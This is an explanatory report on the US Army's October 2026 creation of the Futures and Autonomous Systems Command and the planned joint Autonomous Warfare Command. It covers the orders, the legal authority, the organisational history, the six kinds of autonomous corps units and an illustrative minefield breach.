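# US Army autonomous units and the autonomy focus of AUSA Annual 2026

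## What did the US Army announce in October 2026?

In October 2026 the United States Army created the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM). Autonomous systems are machines that use their own software to carry out some or all of a task without continuous human steering. Army leaders told FASCOM to develop autonomous units, which are organised around such machines and include soldiers who command, supervise and maintain them. The leaders presented the plan at the Annual Meeting of the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), a conference and arms exhibition in Washington, D.C.

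The day before the Army's order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a larger body, the Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM), to serve all the armed services. News reports covered the two together, and their names are easy to confuse. FASCOM already exists, at least as a renamed headquarters, while AUTOWARCOM is still a plan with a target date of 1 October 2027.

### From the speech to the conference

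Hegseth spoke to a junior audience on 30 September at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia. The Pentagon's account, summarised in *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), gives their pay grades as E-6 and O-3, which are staff sergeants and captains in the Army. He announced six initiatives, including AUTOWARCOM, a new base and an office of religious affairs.

Hegseth drew on Ukraine to argue for it. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he said no single type of drone wins wars and the important thing is a system built to adapt. He wanted troops, engineers and companies to change equipment together in short cycles, with money and decisions closer to front-line units. He also promised new job categories in each military department so people could build careers working with autonomous systems.

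Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle signed the Army's response on 1 October, a memo titled "Army Autonomous Initiatives". Demarest (2026), in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*, saw it first and listed four directives:

1. Establish FASCOM.
2. Create "force structure" (the Army's term for units and the posts in them) for autonomous capability in at least six kinds of formation, including aviation, armour, supply and training.
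3. Designate one official to oversee the buying of autonomous systems, with a list of priorities for the fiscal year that began that day.
4. Open posts for two kinds of specialist, drone operators and robotics technician integrators, in "all applicable Army units".

Telle tied the memo to the speech himself, telling Demarest that Hegseth had made it clear that the Pentagon was done with "bureaucratic inertia".

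On 13 October Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the acting Army chief of staff, presented the plan at the AUSA Annual Meeting. He renamed an existing headquarters, the Futures and Concepts Command, as FASCOM. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Three-star will head Army’s new autonomy command* that Army officials said a three-star general would lead it, without naming one, and designated Fort Rucker, Alabama, as the Army's centre for autonomy in unmanned aircraft. LaNeve said the effort "goes beyond drones", and FASCOM's first task from him was to develop autonomous capabilities for the Army's corps, with units for jobs ranging from artillery to boats. The next day, Hegseth appeared at the conference with the civilian heads of the military departments and said that each service would set up its own command to work under AUTOWARCOM, as Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss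 ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Accounts of when FASCOM began differ slightly. Lawrence wrote that Telle "established" it on 1 October. Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, described the memo as an order to the Army's vice chief of staff to establish it. Both accounts can be true if the memo was the order and LaNeve's renaming, twelve days later, was the first visible step in carrying it out.

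According to Aviation Week's *Debrief*, the Army ordered "the creation of autonomous units". But Lawrence, working from the Army's press release, reports that LaNeve told FASCOM to develop capabilities and named the kinds of unit he had in mind. Such a unit needs soldiers, machines, a place in the budget and a commander above it, and Lawrence does not mention any already in service. He does mention experimental units, supported by FASCOM, that will receive some of the first graduates of the robotics technician course.

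### Why the Army chose the AUSA Annual Meeting

AUSA is a private non-profit association, not part of the Army, and a general's statement does not gain legal force by being made on its stage. Its 2026 meeting ran from 12 to 14 October and brought together defence industry officials, lawmakers and military personnel from around the world, according to Defense News' *Recap* (2026). *Recap* also reports that automation and unmanned systems dominated the displays.

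The event is part conference and part trade fair. *Army Redesignates Futures Command as Autonomy Command at AUSA 2026* (2026) lists, among other news, three new air defence systems from the Israeli company IAI, a rocket-motor agreement between Avio and Lockheed Martin, and a call from Poland's defence minister for American companies to build plants in Europe. At the event, an Army general also described a "shoot-off" for additional makers of interceptor missiles.

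The conference is convenient for an Army leader with a plan to equip because the companies that would build the machines attend, as do some of the legislators who vote on the money. LaNeve told the companies, "We are not walking away from modernization", a message Sampson (2026) put in the headline of *LaNeve to industry*. The Army had also approached industry before the conference with Operation Jailbreak, an August hackathon on making different companies' systems exchange data.

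Officials at a trade fair want their audience's interest and investment, so their speeches are good evidence of what the Army intends but weak evidence of what it has. Telle's memo is firmer evidence because it assigned specific tasks to subordinates who have to answer for them.

### An Army command and a combatant command

The American military separates preparing forces from using them. The Army recruits, trains and equips soldiers, and headquarters such as FASCOM do part of that work by designing new kinds of units and testing whether they work. A combatant command takes forces from the services and directs them in operations, or supports operations across the services.

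Title 10 of the United States Code, published by govinfo as *Title 10—Armed Forces*, defines a unified combatant command as one that has "broad, continuing missions" and draws its forces from two or more military departments. Unless the President directs otherwise, orders go from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then directly to the combatant commander. The Army chief of staff is not in that chain of command. The Secretary of the Army assigns forces to combatant commands as the Secretary of Defense directs, and unassigned forces stay with the Army.

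If FASCOM develops a unit of unmanned supply boats, for example, the Army would staff and equip it, and a commander responsible for the Pacific might one day deploy it.

The US military has eleven combatant commands, some responsible for a region and others for a type of task, according to Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The newest is Space Command, created in 2019. AUTOWARCOM would be the twelfth, as Peniston noted in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026), and would be responsible for a type of task.

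AUTOWARCOM would also blur the division just described. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", which means some of the powers over equipment and personnel that normally belong to the Army, Navy and Air Force. *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (Myers, 2026) describes FASCOM, the Army's new command, as the Army component of AUTOWARCOM, meaning the part of the joint command that the Army supplies. FASCOM would then answer to the Army on some matters and to a four-star commander outside the Army on others. For now there is no such commander, and FASCOM works for the Army alone.

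### AUTOWARCOM's timetable, and whether Congress must approve it

Hegseth gave the preparatory work to a team named Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army. A Pentagon memo of 30 September has the same name. The team's leaders are Owen West, who took leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology), and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. In an open letter of 21 October, summarised in *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), they proposed to judge their success by how quickly a problem in the field gets a working solution that can be produced at scale.

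West and Strasiser set dates for the plan in a one-page memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team was to send guidance to the armed forces, and direct the services on robotics careers, by 4 December. It is to confer with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, and the Pentagon is to put forward a commander by 7 January 2027. In September, Hegseth's department gave 1 October 2027 as the date the command would be established. West and Strasiser now give the same date for "initial operational capability", the point at which an organisation can begin to do its job. Full strength would come later.

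Vincent's December article also states that a new unified combatant command "requires statutory authorization", meaning an act of Congress. But under section 161 of Title 10, as it stood in August 2025, the President establishes combatant commands through the Secretary of Defense, with the advice of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Outside wartime, the President must notify Congress and brief it within 60 days after establishing a command. Under this power, Donald Trump ordered the establishment of Space Command by memorandum in December 2018, and Barack Obama approved the closure of Joint Forces Command the same way in January 2011.

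Congress still has considerable influence over what AUTOWARCOM could become. Trump's 2018 memorandum provided for Senate confirmation of Space Command's commander, and the Pentagon's nominee for AUTOWARCOM can expect the same. Apart from setting up the headquarters, a command with service-like authorities would probably seek its own section of Title 10, like those for the special operations and cyber commands. The start-up funds also depend on Congress. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that they are to come from a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that can pass the Senate by simple majority, and that its passage was in doubt.

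The President can probably create a twelfth combatant command without a vote in Congress, but it might be more limited than the one Hegseth described at Quantico. West and Strasiser seem to agree, writing that if legislation does not come, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress may not oppose the idea, however. Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* that the Senate Armed Services Committee had put a four-star command for robot warfare into its version of the annual defence bill in June, months before the speech.

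The Army issued its October orders without waiting for any of this. Telle can reorganise Army headquarters under his own department's authority. If AUTOWARCOM were delayed, FASCOM would remain in place, but without the joint command it is supposed to feed.

### Brigade, division, corps

LaNeve's instruction was to start with capabilities at the level of a corps, which commands several divisions and can have tens of thousands of soldiers. A three-star general usually leads a corps, and the same rank is planned for the head of FASCOM. A division has some 10,000 to 15,000 or more soldiers under a two-star general, and consists of several brigades with artillery, aviation and supply units. A brigade has roughly 3,000 to 5,000 soldiers, usually under a colonel.

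"Corps-level" refers to what a corps headquarters controls directly instead of handing down to its divisions, typically things with long reach or in short supply, such as long-range rockets. A corps-level unit is not itself a corps and may have only a few hundred soldiers. FASCOM's first task is at this level, so it is distinct from work on the small quadcopters that an infantry squad carries.

### What "autonomous" covers

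A soldier using remote control might drive an uncrewed truck carrying ammunition to a forward position by watching its camera feed and steering by radio. If the enemy jams the radio link, the soldier loses control of the truck.

Partial autonomy takes many forms. The simplest is a convoy in which a soldier drives the first vehicle and software steers the trucks behind and keeps them spaced apart, though a human still picks the road. A fully autonomous truck receives a destination, plans its own route, and finds another if a crater blocks the way. A person still decides whether to send the ammunition and where. Supply is a natural early use because drivers on a known road are easy targets. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, has urged the Pentagon to adopt autonomous ground vehicles partly to reduce the risk to troops.

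A machine can operate at several of these levels at once. A truck might plan its own route but carry a machine gun that only a soldier can fire. For that reason, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, recommends that anyone who calls a system autonomous should specify which functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will hold in practice.

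*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, divides autonomy into two layers. The first operates on a single machine and includes navigation assistance and automatic target recognition, both already routine in Ukraine. The second is software that combines intelligence, keeps aircraft out of each other's way and assigns tasks to hundreds or thousands of machines. According to the paper, truly autonomous networked warfare needs both.

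Telle and LaNeve used the same word, "autonomous", for artillery, boats and vehicles that clear obstacles. Neither Demarest's list of the directives nor Lawrence's report on the conference specifies the level of autonomy the Army wants for any of them.

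## What is the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command?

FASCOM is the Army's former Futures and Concepts Command, renamed and given a new first task. Its staff work out what people and equipment the Army's future units will need and how those units should fight. They also run experiments and oversee research laboratories. Acting Secretary Telle's memo of 1 October ordered the Army to establish FASCOM but assigned most of the memo's work to other offices.

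### What Telle ordered on 1 October

Scanlon gives the fullest account of who received which order in the memo.

| Who has the task | What Telle ordered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Vice chief of staff, the Army's second-ranking general | Establish FASCOM | None |
| Assistant secretary for acquisition, logistics and technology, who oversees weapons buying | Put one office in charge of buying the Army's priority autonomous systems | None reported |
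| The same assistant secretary | Give priority to buying and fielding six types of system, from artillery to supply boats | Fiscal 2028, which ends on 30 September 2028 |
| Force management office, which shapes how the Army organises and equips its units | Work out quickly how to fit autonomous systems into at least six existing types of unit | No date reported |
| Assistant secretary for manpower and personnel policy | Add posts for drone and robotics specialists to all applicable units | None reported |

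Accounts of the one firm deadline appear to differ. Demarest described the list of systems as the focus for "this fiscal year", which ends in September 2027, while Scanlon gives fiscal 2028 as the latest date for fielding them. Both can be right if officials start on the list now and soldiers receive the equipment a year later. That would still be fast for the Army, which often takes many years after writing a requirement to deliver a new vehicle to a unit.

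The force management office has to deal with existing aviation, armour, fires, supply, engineer and training units. FASCOM's job, as LaNeve later described it, is to develop new ones. The Army's work on autonomy is therefore split between two offices.

The order about specialists also builds on jobs the Army already has. Drone operators (career code 15X) are enlisted soldiers, and robotics technician integrators (390A) are warrant officers, technical experts who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. A new post allows a unit to have one of these specialists but does not supply one. The first robotics technicians finished their course only in October, so many of the new posts could stay empty for some time.

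Telle did not say who would lead FASCOM, where it would sit or when it would start. An Army spokesperson, Col. Marty Meiners, told Scanlon that the details would come later, and LaNeve supplied some of them at the AUSA Annual Meeting. Earlier in 2026, the Army set up an office to work autonomous technology into its weapons programmes. Neither Telle's memo nor the Army's press release explains whether that office will move under the new purchasing office.

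### Eight years of reorganisation

FASCOM is the latest command to take on planning the future force, a job the Army has moved repeatedly. In 1973 the Army split its main command for US-based troops in two. One of the successors, the Training and Doctrine Command, trained soldiers and planned the future force.

In 2018 Army leaders moved much of the planning to a new Army Futures Command. The U.S. Army's *Army Futures Command* (2018), a notice for soldiers, called this the most significant reorganisation since 1973. The new command joined three others in the Army's top tier. Most of its parts already existed, including the Army's research and engineering command, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s New Futures Command Will Be Fourth Major Command*. In the U.S. Army's *Army announces Austin as the home of new Army Futures Command*, Ryan McCarthy, then the Army's under secretary, called the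 change "a restructuring and de-layering".

The U.S. Army (2018) planned three organisations within Futures Command. Futures and Concepts would identify and rank the Army's needs, Combat Development would devise solutions, and Combat Systems would engineer and produce them. FASCOM descends from Futures and Concepts, the organisation least involved with hardware.

Futures Command soon ran into a dispute over its role in buying weapons. In 2022 Christine Wormuth, then Army secretary, signed a directive that narrowed that role and put the Army's acquisition office back in the lead on established programmes, Defense Daily reported in *New Army Memo Narrows Futures Command’s Role, Reasserts ASA (ALT)’s Responsibilities*. Telle kept the same division in 2026 by making the assistant secretary for acquisition, not FASCOM, responsible for buying autonomous systems.

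Robots were already part of Futures Command's work. Its last commander, Gen. James Rainey, had a slogan for them, "We will never again trade blood for first contact", meaning that machines, not soldiers, should meet the enemy first. An Army Times review of the command's seven years credited it with helping the Army put new technology into operational units while bypassing the usual slow development and testing process.

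Futures Command ended with the Army Transformation Initiative, a programme of cuts and reorganisation that Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll and Gen. Randy George, then the chief of staff, launched in spring 2025. They set out its main points in the U.S. Army's *Letter to the Force*. The Army would cut 1,000 headquarters staff posts, move money from single programmes to broader groups of capabilities, and merge Futures Command with the Training and Doctrine Command. The merger would put planning and training back in one command, seven years after the Army had separated them.

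Autonomy was one of the initiative's themes from the start. Defense One (2025) reported a 2027 deadline for "AI-driven command and control" at the headquarters of divisions, corps and larger theatre commands. An official also told the outlet that the Army no longer wanted an armoured personnel carrier it had been buying since 2019, calling it "a box with tracks" whose work an autonomous vehicle could do.

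A week after the announcement, George named the merged organisation the Transformation and Training Command (T2COM) at a congressional hearing, as Army Times reported in *Army names newly combined futures and training command*. Gen. David Hodne became its commander. According to the U.S. Army's *Transformation and Training Command activated*, its three subordinate commands were the Futures and Concepts Command, one for recruiting, and one for combined-arms training and doctrine.

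The Futures and Concepts Command held its activation ceremony at Fort Eustis, Virginia, on 12 February 2026, but the order read there dated its activation to October 2025, according to Army Times' *Army marks elevation of futures and concepts to full command* (2026). An Army command can thus exist on paper for months before its ceremony, which makes the uncertainty over FASCOM's exact starting date less surprising. The Futures and Concepts Command kept its name for about a year, until eight months after the ceremony.

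### The commands below it

Borgeson (2026), in *U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command activated under T2COM*, put the command's size in February at more than 25,000 people worldwide. Few of them can be planners at Fort Eustis. Most of them probably work for the subordinate commands, three of which Lawrence named in October.

The Combat Capabilities Development Command runs the Army's research laboratories and engineering centres. Its work ranges from new materials and explosives to helicopters, radios and armoured vehicles, and its scientists and engineers often build the first prototype before a company takes over production. It is the most useful part of what FASCOM inherited, because its vehicle centre near Detroit has spent years developing self-driving software for military trucks and combat vehicles.

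The Medical Research and Development Command, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, works on vaccines, blood products, wound treatment and medical equipment for soldiers. Little of this work involves autonomous units, although the command's researchers have studied robots that could carry the wounded off a battlefield. The command is part of FASCOM because it was previously part of the Futures and Concepts Command.

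The Joint Modernization Command, at Fort Bliss, Texas, sends teams to exercises to judge whether new equipment and new kinds of unit work, especially alongside the other services and allies. In June 2026 two of its teams went to the exercises Pacific Fury and Valiant Shield to assess a new Army headquarters for the Pacific and its part in defending Guam, according to Soldier Systems' *Exercises Put Army’s Newest Multi-Domain Formation to the Test* (2026). FASCOM will need similar assessments of its autonomous units, and it already has people who know how to do them.

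### What the new name changes

When the Army redesignates a unit, it changes the unit's official name or number. The people and equipment stay the same unless the Army reorganises the unit at the same time. LaNeve's announcement therefore settled the command's name, but changing its powers, people or funds requires further decisions.

The mission has changed the most. The Futures and Concepts Command had to work out what the whole Army should look like years ahead. Borgeson called it the Army's primary organisation for concepts, experiments and requirements (formal statements of what new equipment must be able to do). Smith (2026), in *U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command Activates*, described it as "the engine room for transforming the Army". That work covers crewed tanks and field hospitals as well as drones. LaNeve added autonomous capabilities for the corps as a priority, but neither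 Lawrence nor Sampson reports that he moved any of the older work elsewhere. Army officials told Lawrence that FASCOM would "integrate and ultimately accelerate" what the subordinate commands were doing. If the same planners now do both, either the older work will slow down or autonomy will get less attention than the new name suggests.

FASCOM has gained little formal authority so far. Its staff can write the requirement for a robot that clears minefields, and its engineers can build a prototype for soldiers to try. But the assistant secretary's new office would sign the contract, the force management office would work out where the robot fits in existing engineer units, and another assistant secretary would add the posts for its operators. A three-star commander with the chief of staff's support can get a lot done by proposing, testing and arguing, but Futures Command had a four-star commander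 and still lost its argument with the acquisition office.

The only new staff the Army has mentioned are some of the first robotics technicians. Lawrence reported that they would go to experimental units that FASCOM supports, while Sampson wrote that FASCOM itself would include them.

No budget for FASCOM appears in the reports of the announcement. Congress gives the Army money for particular purposes, and renaming a headquarters does not increase that money or change what the Army can spend it on. The laboratories presumably keep the research funds they had. At the AUSA Annual Meeting, LaNeve said the Army was sprinting towards modernisation, but with "a recognition that resources are not endless", which suggests that a large new budget is unlikely.

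### Is it an old headquarters with a new sign?

A sceptic could reasonably argue that FASCOM is mostly a renamed command. Sampson reported LaNeve's news as "a new name" for the command that shapes the future force, which was literally true on the day LaNeve announced it. FASCOM kept the same rank of commander and the same subordinate commands. Some of its supposedly new subjects also predate it. The Futures and Concepts Command's news page lists an article on an autonomous breaching system from January 2026, nine months before LaNeve gave FASCOM breaching as a task.

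LaNeve also had reason to want a visible gesture. The Army had drawn criticism for closing an experimental drone battalion in Europe less than a year after launching it, and he was trying to convince companies that it still meant to buy their machines. Renaming a headquarters is quick and cheap, and doing it at a trade fair attracts press coverage.

But LaNeve also told FASCOM to develop particular kinds of autonomous unit for a corps through experiments and tests, a task its predecessor did not have in this form. Unlike a request for ideas, which a planning staff can satisfy with a document, this order raises the question of when soldiers will see such a unit.

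How significant this is depends on whether FASCOM will have its own units or only create them, which the reports describe differently. Lawrence wrote that it "will create" formations for long-range fires, logistics and other jobs, while Sampson, citing an Army release from the same day, wrote that it "will have" them. If FASCOM only creates units, it will design and test them and then hand them to a corps, much as the Futures and Concepts Command might have done. Having its own units would give it troops and machines to lead, which its predecessor did not have. The Army has not published an organisation chart that would show which description is correct.

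Sceptics are right for now that FASCOM is an old headquarters with a new name, but its job is narrower and easier to test than before. A first experimental unit with named soldiers, permanent posts and its own funding would be good evidence that more than the name has changed, while another year of concept papers would suggest that little else has.

### Who leads it, and who it answers to

No appointment to FASCOM's three-star post seems to have become public by early December. Lt. Gen. Michael McCurry took command of the Futures and Concepts Command in February and still led it when LaNeve renamed it, so he presumably remained in charge, at least for the time being. He already has the rank the Army wants for the post, so it could keep him. The Army did not say in October that it would, which suggests that it was considering someone else or that the choice was waiting on other decisions.

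The Trump administration nominated LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, for the permanent post in November, according to *LaNeve formally nominated for Army chief of staff role* (Sampson, 2026). A new chief can more easily drop a project started by an acting one. If the Senate confirms LaNeve, he could be there for several years to ask about the results of the first task he set FASCOM.

FASCOM's place in the chain of command is less clear, but it probably still belongs to T2COM. The Futures and Concepts Command answered to Hodne, the four-star head of T2COM, who answered to the Army's leadership. Neither Scanlon nor Lawrence reports any change to this arrangement. Telle gave the vice chief of staff the job of establishing FASCOM, but that does not determine who supervises it afterwards.

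That arrangement would fit poorly with FASCOM's planned role in AUTOWARCOM. As the Army component that Myers describes, FASCOM would normally lead the soldiers the Army contributes. Army Cyber Command, for comparison, also has a three-star commander, who answers to the Army's top leadership for training and equipping soldiers and to the joint Cyber Command for operations, with no other Army command in between.

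To follow that model, the Army would probably have to take FASCOM out of T2COM, which would separate the planners from the trainers again only a year or two after the Army merged them. It could also leave the planners and laboratories with Hodne and build a smaller headquarters for the units that go to AUTOWARCOM, but FASCOM would then lose much of what it has just inherited. Or it could leave FASCOM where it is and have its commander report to two four-star officers, Hodne on the design of units and the head of AUTOWARCOM on their use. The Army can delay the choice while AUTOWARCOM has no commander and FASCOM has no units to send it.

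## Which autonomous units did the Army order, and how are they meant to work?

LaNeve's order to FASCOM on 13 October named six kinds of unit for the Army's corps: fires (attacks by artillery, rockets, missiles or attack drones), watercraft, armoured reconnaissance, breaching (opening a path through mines, ditches, wire and other obstacles), paired crewed and uncrewed helicopters, and aerial surveillance. None seems to have existed as a permanent unit by early December. Army officials have spoken of experimental units, and the Army's laboratories and contractors have prototypes of some of the machines.

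### The wording of the orders

Lawrence writes that LaNeve "tasked" FASCOM with developing the capabilities, but activating a unit takes a further order. Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026) makes a stronger claim with the word "creates", though "to test" fits what officials told Lawrence about experimental units. The most likely reading is that the Army will try out temporary units first and make permanent the ones that work.

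The U.S. Army's list of news releases, which runs to 29 October, is consistent with that reading. It includes the announcement of FASCOM but none of an autonomous unit being activated. This is weak evidence, since the Army would be unlikely to issue a national release about an experimental platoon.

The buying priorities that Demarest quoted from Telle's memo of 1 October are close to LaNeve's list: fires, combat vehicles, resupply by watercraft, breachers, and surveillance and targeting. Only the helicopters have no obvious counterpart. Telle assigned the vice chief of staff to establish FASCOM, and LaNeve holds that post while also acting as chief (Knowles, 2026, *'Beating heart of Army Aviation'*).

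The list of units may still change. Officials also told Lawrence that FASCOM would create "capability-based formations" for long-range fires, protection, tanks, logistics and obstacle breaching. LaNeve's six units don't include protection, which in the Army covers air defence, or tanks, unless the officials meant armoured reconnaissance. His list does include helicopters and surveillance, which the officials didn't mention.

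### Which corps would get them

Federal News Network lists I, III, V and XVIII Airborne Corps among the subjects of its report. Lawrence does not link any type of unit to a particular corps, or give the units' sizes or starting dates.

The role of each corps suggests which autonomous units might suit it, though these pairings are guesses. I Corps, in Washington State, prepares for war in the Pacific, where uncrewed boats could supply troops on islands. III Corps, in Texas, has much of the Army's armour, so armoured reconnaissance and breaching would suit it. V Corps has a forward headquarters in Poland and would have to plan for Russian artillery, which makes uncrewed missile launchers attractive. XVIII Airborne Corps includes the 101st Airborne Division, whose soldiers go into battle by helicopter. The Army might prefer to try the same kind of unit in two places, because mud in Poland and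 surf in the Pacific would damage different parts of a machine.

### Why start with a corps?

As recently as February, the Army's buying office for autonomy, CPE Mission Autonomy, named armoured, Stryker and mobile brigades as the "top priority" in the U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026). LaNeve's order does not cancel that work, and it assigns FASCOM to work at a level above the brigades.

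Lawrence reports no explanation from LaNeve, but the equipment has a long reach and is in short supply, which are the usual reasons for keeping equipment at corps level. One boat may serve a whole chain of islands. If each brigade had its own breaching robots, most would sit idle for much of a campaign, whereas a corps can lend one breaching unit to whichever division faces a minefield.

A specialist unit might also be better at making the Army's ground, air and command systems work together. Tony Gibbs, who runs CPE Mission Autonomy, told Inside Unmanned Systems in *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* that separate offices had bought these systems "in silos". The units that received the equipment then had to integrate it. An infantry battalion has few people who can do that, but a unit built around robots could have them on its permanent staff.

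The drawback is that a brigade facing an unexpected minefield would have to ask its division for help, and the division would have to ask the corps. The robots might be hours away, and their soldiers might never have trained with the brigade.

For an infantry squad, by contrast, a small drone is one more piece of equipment, like a machine gun, and the squad's job stays the same. *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Launches Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course* (Herlick, 2025) describes a three-week course at Fort Rucker in August 2025, where 28 students trained to fly cheap drones through a video headset. The students included infantrymen and scouts, and they were meant to go back and teach their own units.

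In August 2026 the Army chose six companies to develop robots that carry supplies forward and wounded soldiers back, and can extend the radio network, according to *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026). The robots are to support infantry units that would exist without them, so these units also differ from autonomous units, which would have no purpose without their machines.

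The Army has also tried units that mix soldiers and robots. In March 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported a plan to field the first such platoons by 2027. One experimental robot platoon, described in the U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration*, had a headquarters and two squads, each with both air and ground robots. With a handful of robots under a lieutenant, it was far smaller than a unit that a three-star general could send to the decisive point of a battle.

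### What each unit would do

An autonomous fires unit would strike distant targets, most likely with the Autonomous Multi-Domain Launcher, a truck-mounted missile launcher that can drive without a crew. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the launcher uses the Army's five-ton truck, and that the Army was closely following ROGUE Fires, a smaller Marine Corps vehicle that carries two anti-ship missiles. ROGUE Fires is remotely operated, and in January 2025 the Marines announced $30 million to make its navigation more autonomous.

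An uncrewed launcher is attractive because firing a missile gives away its position, and an enemy with good radar can shoot back within minutes. With the cab empty, the Army would lose a truck but no crew. Soldiers would still choose the targets and hiding places, and reload and repair the launcher. Reloading is awkward because the missiles are heavy and the people handling them have to meet the truck somewhere.

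Watercraft units would carry supplies from ships to shore and between islands. The U.S. Army's *Army G-4 Charts the Course for Autonomous Watercraft* argues that software should handle long and dangerous crossings so that Army mariners can concentrate on tactical decisions. It also notes that an enemy can quickly find and destroy a fixed supply base, which is a reason to spread cargo over many vessels.

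This work has moved from planning to demonstrations. In a ship-to-shore demonstration reported in the U.S. Army's *Redefining logistics*, Spc. Luke Ferguson, an Army diver, said that by the second day he knew how to track the system, communicate with it and control it by hand. Maj. Gen. Gavin Gardner, who commands the Army's main supply organisation in the Pacific, told Warrior Maven that people on the US East Coast had for a time controlled an autonomous vessel off Hawaii. This demonstrated long-distance communications as much as autonomy, and China would try to cut the link in a war.

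Armoured reconnaissance troops find the enemy ahead of the main force and are often the first to be shot at. The robot would probably be an uncrewed tracked vehicle with cameras and perhaps a gun, such as the Ripsaw M5. Soldiers would follow in crewed vehicles, watch its camera feed and decide whether to fight or go round.

This may be the least mature of the six. In May, Gibbs told Breaking Defense (2026) that reconnaissance, overwatch (covering other troops while they move) and keeping contact with crewed units were still in the science-and-technology phase. He said their priority could rise. Five months later, LaNeve named armoured reconnaissance as one of FASCOM's tasks. Either the research had progressed by then, or the Army gave the order before the machines were ready.

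Breaching is further along. Companies have offered the Army machines ranging from adapted commercial equipment to purpose-built robots, all with interchangeable attachments, in a project it calls EABC. The Army plans to have a unit assess the machines in early 2027 and then to decide on production, which gives breaching the nearest firm date of any of the six. The Army's own researchers are also developing a system, which the U.S. Army's *Autonomous Breaching System will surpass legacy systems to enhance breaching operations* describes as still maturing.

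There is a good argument for putting breaching and supply first. Inside Defense's *Army wants to incorporate autonomy into terrain-shaping missions* reported that Command Sgt. Maj. William Justice told an industry meeting the two jobs offered "opportunity quickly to save soldiers' lives". A machine can also do part of either job without having to choose a human target.

The helicopter units keep pilots in the cockpit. According to Lawrence, the Army wants pilots to use images from an uncrewed aircraft's sensors to aim at targets beyond the horizon. The pilot can stay low behind a hill while the uncrewed aircraft flies above it, exposed to danger. The Army has paired Apache attack helicopters with fixed-wing drones since the 2010s. The new element is an uncrewed helicopter, which could hover and land beside the crewed one. Lawrence does not name the uncrewed model.

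An aerial surveillance unit would watch a large area for the corps and pass targets to the fires unit. Its aircraft are harder to predict than the other units' equipment. The Army has retired the Shadow, a drone that brigades used for reconnaissance, and decided in 2025 to stop buying the larger Gray Eagle. A replacement might be one big aircraft or many cheap ones. Either way, soldiers would shift from flying the aircraft to interpreting its images, because an aircraft that can patrol by itself still needs someone to judge whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher or a civilian truck.

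### An illustration: breaching a minefield

Suppose a brigade has to cross a minefield with a ditch behind it, and enemy infantry with anti-tank missiles cover it from a ridge. The corps has lent the brigade an autonomous breaching unit. This example is invented, but the five steps come from Army doctrine.

1. *Suppress.* The brigade fires at the ridge so that the enemy cannot aim at the breach. Drones can find the missile teams, and a robot with a remotely controlled machine gun can join in. The *Human-Machine Integration* article describes an experimental vehicle, called ORIGIN, that can carry such a weapon or a launcher for attack drones. Soldiers approve the targets, and most of the fire would still come from crewed guns and tanks.
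2. *Obscure.* Smoke hides the crossing point. ORIGIN can carry a smoke generator too, and this is about the best job in the whole operation for a robot: it is simple, dangerous and does not call for much judgement. An officer still has to choose the moment, because wind can blow the smoke away or back over the brigade. Smoke also blinds the cameras that many robots steer by.
3. *Secure.* Troops control the ground around the crossing point so that enemy soldiers cannot interfere with the work. Robots and drones can keep watch on the approaches. Holding ground is another matter, since it involves searching trenches, taking prisoners and dealing with whatever turns up, and infantry would do nearly all of it.
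4. *Reduce.* An uncrewed vehicle fires a line charge, a rocket that pulls a long string of explosives across the mines, and the explosion clears most of a lane about 100 metres long. A second vehicle pushes a plough or roller through to catch what is left, and another fills the ditch. Machines could take over most of this step, which today puts engineers in the middle of a minefield. Soldiers would check that the lane is safe, and would need a way to drag out a robot that breaks down and blocks it.
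5. *Assault.* The brigade drives through and attacks the enemy on the far side. A few robots could go first to draw fire. The attack itself would remain the work of crewed tanks and infantry.

By this count, machines could do most of the obscuring and reducing, help with the suppressing, and contribute little to the other two steps. Gibbs envisions a larger role for them. In the U.S. Army's report on the launch of his office, he described machines that would scout, lay smoke and direct suppressive fire in support of a "fully autonomous breaching operation".

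A Ripsaw M5 running Overland AI software has already cleared mines autonomously in a demonstration, according to The Washington Times (2026). That covers part of the fourth step, but timing may be the harder problem. Even if each machine does its own job properly, the breach can fail if the smoke thins before the line charge goes off or the guns stop while the plough is still in the lane. For now, a commander coordinates the sequence by radio.

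### The soldiers who would run them

The Army's first ten robotics technician integrators, all warrant officers in Army special operations, graduated at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, on 2 October. The idea dates from 2022, according to *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* (Lawrence, 2026). Chief Warrant Officer 5 Michael Updike, who designed the programme, told Lawrence that headquarters at brigade level and above did not understand how to use robots in their operations.

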